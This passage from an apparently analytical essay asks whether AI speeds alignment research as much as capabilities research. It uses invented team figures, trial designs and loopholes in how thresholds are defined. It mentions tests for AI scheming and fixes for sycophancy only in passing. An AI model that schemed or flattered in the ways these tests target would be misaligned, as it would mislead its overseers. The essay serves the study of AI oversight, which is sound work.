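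The tax may be highest when AI is moderately superhuman. AI about as capable as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, partly because it would struggle to build a rival laboratory or hide inside a company that was looking for it. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, earlier systems may have worked out the general theory of how to align it. Moderately superhuman AI would be dangerous before that theory was ready. The automation of one field could also run furthest ahead of another at this stage, because people limit the pace of every field earlier and AI can probably do all of them well later. The claim about later AI is the weakest part of this argument, because AI might remain poor at the philosophical parts of alignment long after it surpassed people at everything easier to check.

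A peak of this kind can cause a developer to fail even if its totals look fine. For example, four years of progress at the old pace could be divided into three stages, with alignment research running twice as fast as capabilities research throughout.

| Stage | Old-pace progress | Work needed by the end of the stage | Work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 years | 1 team-year | 4 team-years |
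| Peak | 1 year | 7 | 6 |
| Late | 1 year | 8 | 8 |

The team completes all eight team-years of work it needs, but only seven of them by the end of the peak. If a is 4 at that point, a three-month delay then would add the missing team-year, but the same delay in the late stage would come too late.

Bowkis and colleagues describe automated alignment as a series of such deadlines. Each generation of AI helps align the next, and the hope is that the capability gap between them stays small enough for the older one to do the research. Faster progress makes the deadlines harder to meet even if the gaps stay the same size. If every generation needs two team-years of alignment work, the speedup *a* has to be 2 when generations arrive once a year, and 8 when they arrive every three months.

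### Work that cannot be hurried

The formula gives a team-year the same value whether the work is done in parallel or one step at a time. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives an example in which this fails. Aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 can be shared among many people. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of shareable work.

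The example is an argument against the common defence that research advancing both fields is worthwhile if it helps alignment more than capabilities. This differential acceleration can look worthwhile in the simple formula. At a = 1.5 and c = 1.9, bringing danger half a year closer at the old pace loses 0.4 team-years, so a project that completes one team-year appears to be a net gain. But the project is not a net gain if it uses up calendar time that a slower problem needed.

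The relative definition therefore needs a second condition. If the longest chain of dependent steps takes S years at human speed, and AI makes that chain s times faster, then:

T/c + D ≥ S/s

If Soares's problems take 25 years and danger is 26 years away at the old pace, c = 1.9 brings danger in 13.7 years, so AI has to make the slowest reasoning at least 1.8 times faster. An AI that thinks quickly might manage that, but it can't shorten the time an observation takes. If a team wants to check that a fix for sycophancy lasts through 18 months of ordinary use, the 25 months in the first example are enough. At c = 3 the team would have only 16 months, and no value of a would help.

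Researchers and commentators disagree about how much alignment work is like this. Soares thinks many people could study a finished artificial mind in parallel, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds may take a new generation of researchers. In the comments on his essay, one reader objected that engineering is much easier to divide up than the essay's mathematical examples. Another replied that alignment has not yet reached the engineering stage. A third thought that people might not need a complete theory if progress beyond human ability is slow. They could develop a craft good enough for current AI, then use that AI to extend the craft to the next system before building it. The reader called this condition "alignment escape velocity". The 2026 experiments on known failures fit this hope fairly well, but they provide little evidence about finding the concepts Soares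 had in mind.

Some of the slow work lies outside research. Chan and colleagues note that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up when AI does. Cotra recommends starting early on projects with long lead times, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines against engineered diseases. An alignment team could likewise start its longest studies first and leave the quick experiments for later, when AI will be better at them.

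### What holds when nobody knows the totals

Nobody knows how large W is. Alignment could be fairly easy, or it could take more work than anyone can do in time. W can also grow as models improve, because old tests become too easy and researchers have to rebuild them for each model.

T is disputed too. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers expect this automation to accelerate capabilities rapidly, while others regard AI as one more software tool for researchers. People also disagree about which capability counts as dangerous, so two people with the same forecast could use different values of T. A developer that claimed to have met the relative threshold would be relying on two guesses.

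Comparing a with c requires neither guess. If alignment research has sped up less than capabilities research, AI has reduced the amount of alignment work that people can finish in time, unless they also delay AI development. The two fields do not need a common unit, because we measure each one's speed against its own past. A company could track how fast its capability index rises and how quickly its alignment team halves the rate of an unfamiliar failure, then compare the factors by which the two speeds have increased. Chan and colleagues consider AI evaluations and staff surveys the most straightforward ways to compare progress in automating the two kinds of research, though surveys have the weaknesses already described.

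The ratio also turns vague optimism into a claim that people can check against evidence. An optimist who thinks alignment would have been on schedule without AI must expect a to be at least as large as c, or at least twice c if they think the field had only half the time it needed.

A fixed threshold can also become too low over time. If a is 3 and danger is four years away at the old pace, researchers complete about 6.3 team-years of work when c is 1.9, but only three when c is 4. A developer that declared a threefold speedup sufficient would have to check again whenever capabilities research accelerated.

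The value of a delay does not depend on T or W either. In the first example, AI left the researchers about 0.8 team-years worse off. At a = 1.5, a delay of about seven months would make up the loss, and each further month would let them do as much research as they could in 1.5 months without AI.

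## Applying every definition to one research team

Suppose a developer employs 40 alignment researchers and has measured how much AI helps with each part of their work. All the figures for this team are invented. The table below shows how each researcher spent a 40-hour week before AI, and the right-hand columns show what AI has changed.

| Kind of work | Share of time | Hours by hand | AI speedup | Hours with AI | Done by AI unaided |
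|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 35% | 14 | 8x | 1.75 | 60% |
| Experiment design | 25% | 10 | 2x | 5 | 20% |
| Reading and writing | 20% | 8 | 2x | 4 | 30% |
| Choosing problems and judging results | 20% | 8 | 1x | 8 | 0% |
| Whole week | 100% | 40 | 2.1x | 18.75 | 32% |

The assumption that AI gives no help with judgement is pessimistic but not absurd. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that people interviewed at OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The 1x assumed for judgement may therefore not last.

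### The same AI by each measure

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on the old week's work | 40 hours / 18.75 hours | 2.1x |
| Value uplift | Cobb-Douglas function, with time shares as exponents | 2.8x |
| Acceleration of current work | By-hand hours in a week with AI / 40, if people divide their time as before | 3.9x |
| Share of work AI does unaided | Weighted by hours in the old week | 32% |
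| Researcher equivalents | 40 people × 3 agent-workdays | 120 nominal, or 2x progress at λ = 0.5 |
| Expert parity | AI against top experts in all four kinds of work | Not met |
| Cost of inference | 40 people × $2,400 × 250 days | $24 million a year |
| Pace relative to capabilities | 2.1 / 1.9 | 1.1 |

A developer whose plan requires "twice as much research" could say that AI has passed the threshold, but one whose plan requires AI to do half the work, or to match top experts, would have to say it hasn't.

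As with the single researcher, the first three rows differ because of what people do with the time they save. The 2.8x figure depends on how well extra engineering can substitute for judgement. The gain would be 2.1x with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of zero, and 3.9x with a σ of 2. Kwa warns that estimates based on hourly speedups are sensitive to σ, and prefers to start from the increase in output, which already reflects how people have reallocated their time.

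Output has to mean finished work, though. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on software releases. If this team counted lines of code, it might report something close to its 8x engineering speedup.

The 32% share alone can't explain the team's 2.1x speedup. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 32% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the team would be only 1.5 times faster. The rest of the speedup comes from work that people do with AI's help. The share would be 80% if it included every kind of work that AI speeds up, and 49% if the team weighted tasks by its current mix of work instead of its old one. Anthropic's index, which uses a sample of about 15,000 tasks according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures that vary even more with the counting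 rule. In August, Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, led 26% of it, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%.

The 120 nominal equivalents bring the team's total to 160, four times its human staff, which doubles the pace of progress at λ = 0.5. The close match with 2.1x is a coincidence. The count uses OpenAI's August figure of about three agent-workdays per person, which measures how long agents run. By October, the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. That would give this team 228 nominal equivalents and a 2.6x gain, even if its research had not improved. Adjusting for quality lowers the gain. For example, if the agents work three times as fast as people but their output is a tenth as valuable, the 120 become 36 and the gain falls to 1.4x.

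OpenAI's November report includes a survey of 101 people that also suggests a lower figure. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. For this team, that would mean 24 people with AI are worth at least 40 without it, a parallel gain of 1.67x. At λ = 0.5, this equals everyone working only 1.3 times as fast. Respondents may have been reluctant to give up colleagues even in a hypothetical question, so 1.3x is probably closer to a minimum than a best guess.

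Whether $24 million is a good price for AI depends on what else the developer could buy. The same money would pay for 80 more researchers at $300,000 a year each, tripling the size of the team. That would speed up progress by 1.7x if λ = 0.5 or 2.4x if λ = 0.8, compared with 2.1x from AI. AI is therefore the better purchase only if λ is below about 0.7, and nobody has measured λ for alignment research. The price will also go out of date quickly. Three more months of the monthly doubling that Emberson found at OpenAI would raise this team's annual bill to $192 million.

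A ratio of 1.1 would mean that alignment research is slightly gaining on capabilities, but the evidence is too weak to support even that. METR's 95% interval for the capability pace runs from 1.5x to 2.8x, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 down to 0.8. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could hide some of the recent acceleration.

The ratio also compares a gain in labour with a gain in progress. If experiment compute is fixed and the labour exponent is 0.8, the team progresses about 1.8 times as fast and the ratio falls just below 1.

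### More judgement, less engineering

Now suppose choosing problems and judging results takes 40% of the team's time instead of 20%, and engineering takes 15% instead of 35%. The AI and its speedup on each kind of work stay the same.

| Measure | 20% judgement, 35% engineering | 40% judgement, 15% engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on the old week's work | 2.1x | 1.55x |
| Value uplift | 2.8x | 1.9x |
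| Share of work AI does unaided | 32% | 20% |
| Researcher equivalents | 120 nominal | 120 nominal |
| Expert parity | Not met | Not met |
| Cost of inference | $24 million | $24 million |
| Pace relative to capabilities | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The team now loses ground to capabilities research, and a developer that tracked only agent-workdays and spending would not notice. The expert parity result doesn't change either, because AI was already failing at judgement when judgement took up less of the team's week.

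Even if better coding tools made engineering instant, the team's speedup would rise only from 1.55x to 1.6x. Faster judgement would help more, because people on this team already spend 62% of their remaining working time on it. Making judgement 1.25 times faster would raise the speedup to almost 1.8x, and making it about 1.4 times faster would match the 1.9x capability pace. The technology site The Decoder reports that Anthropic has run into a similar limit in its engineering, where human code review has become the new bottleneck.

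The share of time spent on judgement therefore matters more than the exact coding speedup. In the original team, cutting the engineering speedup from 8x to 4x lowers the overall figure only from 2.1x to 1.95x. Overestimating the engineering speedup by that much is quite possible. METR notes that an AI judge's estimates of how long a task would take an experienced engineer probably overstate the time saved, because people usually do the tasks they specialise in and would have been faster than average by hand.

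Judgement is also hard to measure. Chan and colleagues point out that time-tracking software can't record the thinking people do about a problem away from their desks. For example, it wouldn't record a researcher realising on the walk home that two tests for scheming share an assumption, even though that insight is some of the team's most valuable work.

### A complete definition for the team

The developer could write its threshold as follows, filling in all six parts of a testable definition.

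| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Work covered | Research projects selected by the team's leaders, from choosing an approach to a written conclusion |
| Baseline | The same researchers with ordinary software but no AI models |
| Unit | Working days per finished project, including days spent waiting for training runs. A project is finished when the team's leaders accept its conclusion |
| Threshold value | Half as many days with AI as without it (a 2x speedup) |
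| Budget | At most $2,400 of inference per researcher per day at December 2026 list prices, and the same number of chips for experiments with or without AI |
| Evidence | A randomised trial, repeated every six months, in which 20 pairs of researchers each do one project with AI and one without. Each project would take about two weeks by hand. An outside auditor checks the records |

A threshold of 2x is just above METR's estimate of the capability pace, so a team that passes should at least keep up. The trial counts days spent waiting for training runs, so it measures research progress, which makes the comparison with the capability pace fairer. However, two-week projects leave out slow work, such as checking whether a fix lasts through a year of use.

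The auditor needs a guaranteed right to see how the company allocates its chips. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. If the same thing happened here, nobody outside the company could tell whether the pairs with AI had also received more chips.

### Met, not met or undecided

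The developer should set the rule for each verdict before the trial starts. The threshold is met if the whole 95% confidence interval for the speedup is above 2x, and not met if the whole interval is below 2x. Otherwise the result is undecided.

The trial gives a clear answer more often when speedups vary less between pairs. If individual speedups typically differ from the average by a factor of two in either direction, the interval for 20 pairs runs from the measured average speedup divided by 1.4 to that average multiplied by 1.4. An average above about 2.8x would show that the threshold is met, and an average below about 1.4x would show that it isn't.

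The original team, with its speedup of 2.1x, would probably get an interval from about 1.5x to 2.9x, which would leave the result undecided. Its true speedup is so close to the threshold that the developer would need more than 400 comparisons to distinguish the two. The result for the team that spends 40% of its time on judgement would probably also be undecided after 20 comparisons, but 80 would usually be enough to show that the team falls short of the threshold.

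The trial should also count as undecided if many researchers drop out or refuse to work without AI. In a February update on its own trials, METR (2026) suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people comply. Two weeks without AI is much less to ask of researchers than a quarter.

Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic publicly denied a doubling that it called plausible in a private report. An "undecided" verdict would have suited that situation. A company using this rule would publish the interval and say that it did not know. When planning, it should then be cautious and act as if AI had not met the usefulness threshold.

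### Choosing projects that suit the AI

As worded, the definition lets the team's leaders select the projects. They could choose projects that are mostly engineering, such as rerunning known fixes for sycophancy on new models. If such projects are 70% engineering, 15% experiment design, 10% reading and writing, and 5% judgement, the same AI makes them 3.8 times faster. The result would probably meet the threshold, even though the AI was no better at alignment research than before. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the projects done without AI would include just as much engineering.

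Even honest leaders may favor engineering projects, because they have to find 40 projects that two people can finish in two weeks, and engineering projects are the easiest to fit into that time.

The developer can close this loophole by changing the first row of the definition:

*Work covered: projects that an outside researcher draws at random, before the trial, from a list of all the research the safety plan requires. The chance of drawing each kind of work is proportional to the hours it would take by hand.*

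If the plan requires someone to decide whether several safety tests fail independently, that question is on the list and some pairs will get part of it. The draw could still miss a problem that nobody thought to include in the plan.

### Accepting results without judging them

The definition also counts a project as finished when the team's leaders accept its conclusion. With AI producing more results than they can read carefully, the leaders could start accepting results after a quick look. Suppose a researcher with AI spends two hours on judgement instead of eight. The old week's work would then take 12.75 hours instead of 18.75, and the speedup would rise from 2.1x to 3.1x. The team would also pass this way, by cutting back on judgement, the part of the work that AI can't do.

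Researchers may find errors soon after a result appears. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A count of finished papers on the first day would have included all three. Mathematicians can find a sign error by checking each step, but a wrong conclusion about scheming could go undetected for much longer.

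Chan and colleagues propose tracking defects in AI-generated research, including how serious each one is and whether people found it during review or only later. The developer could use such records to change what counts as finished:

*Unit: working days per project. A project is finished when outside reviewers, who don't know whether the researchers used AI, accept its conclusion. Days spent repairing serious defects found in the following three months count towards the total.*

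The team would then gain nothing by rushing if it had to redo a third of its projects properly. The extra work would bring the 12.75 hours back up to 19, a speedup of 2.1x. The developer would also have to wait three months for a verdict.

This wording works only for defects that somebody finds. Chan and colleagues note that experts can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors. If reviewers miss a false assumption that the researchers also missed, the project still counts as finished on time.
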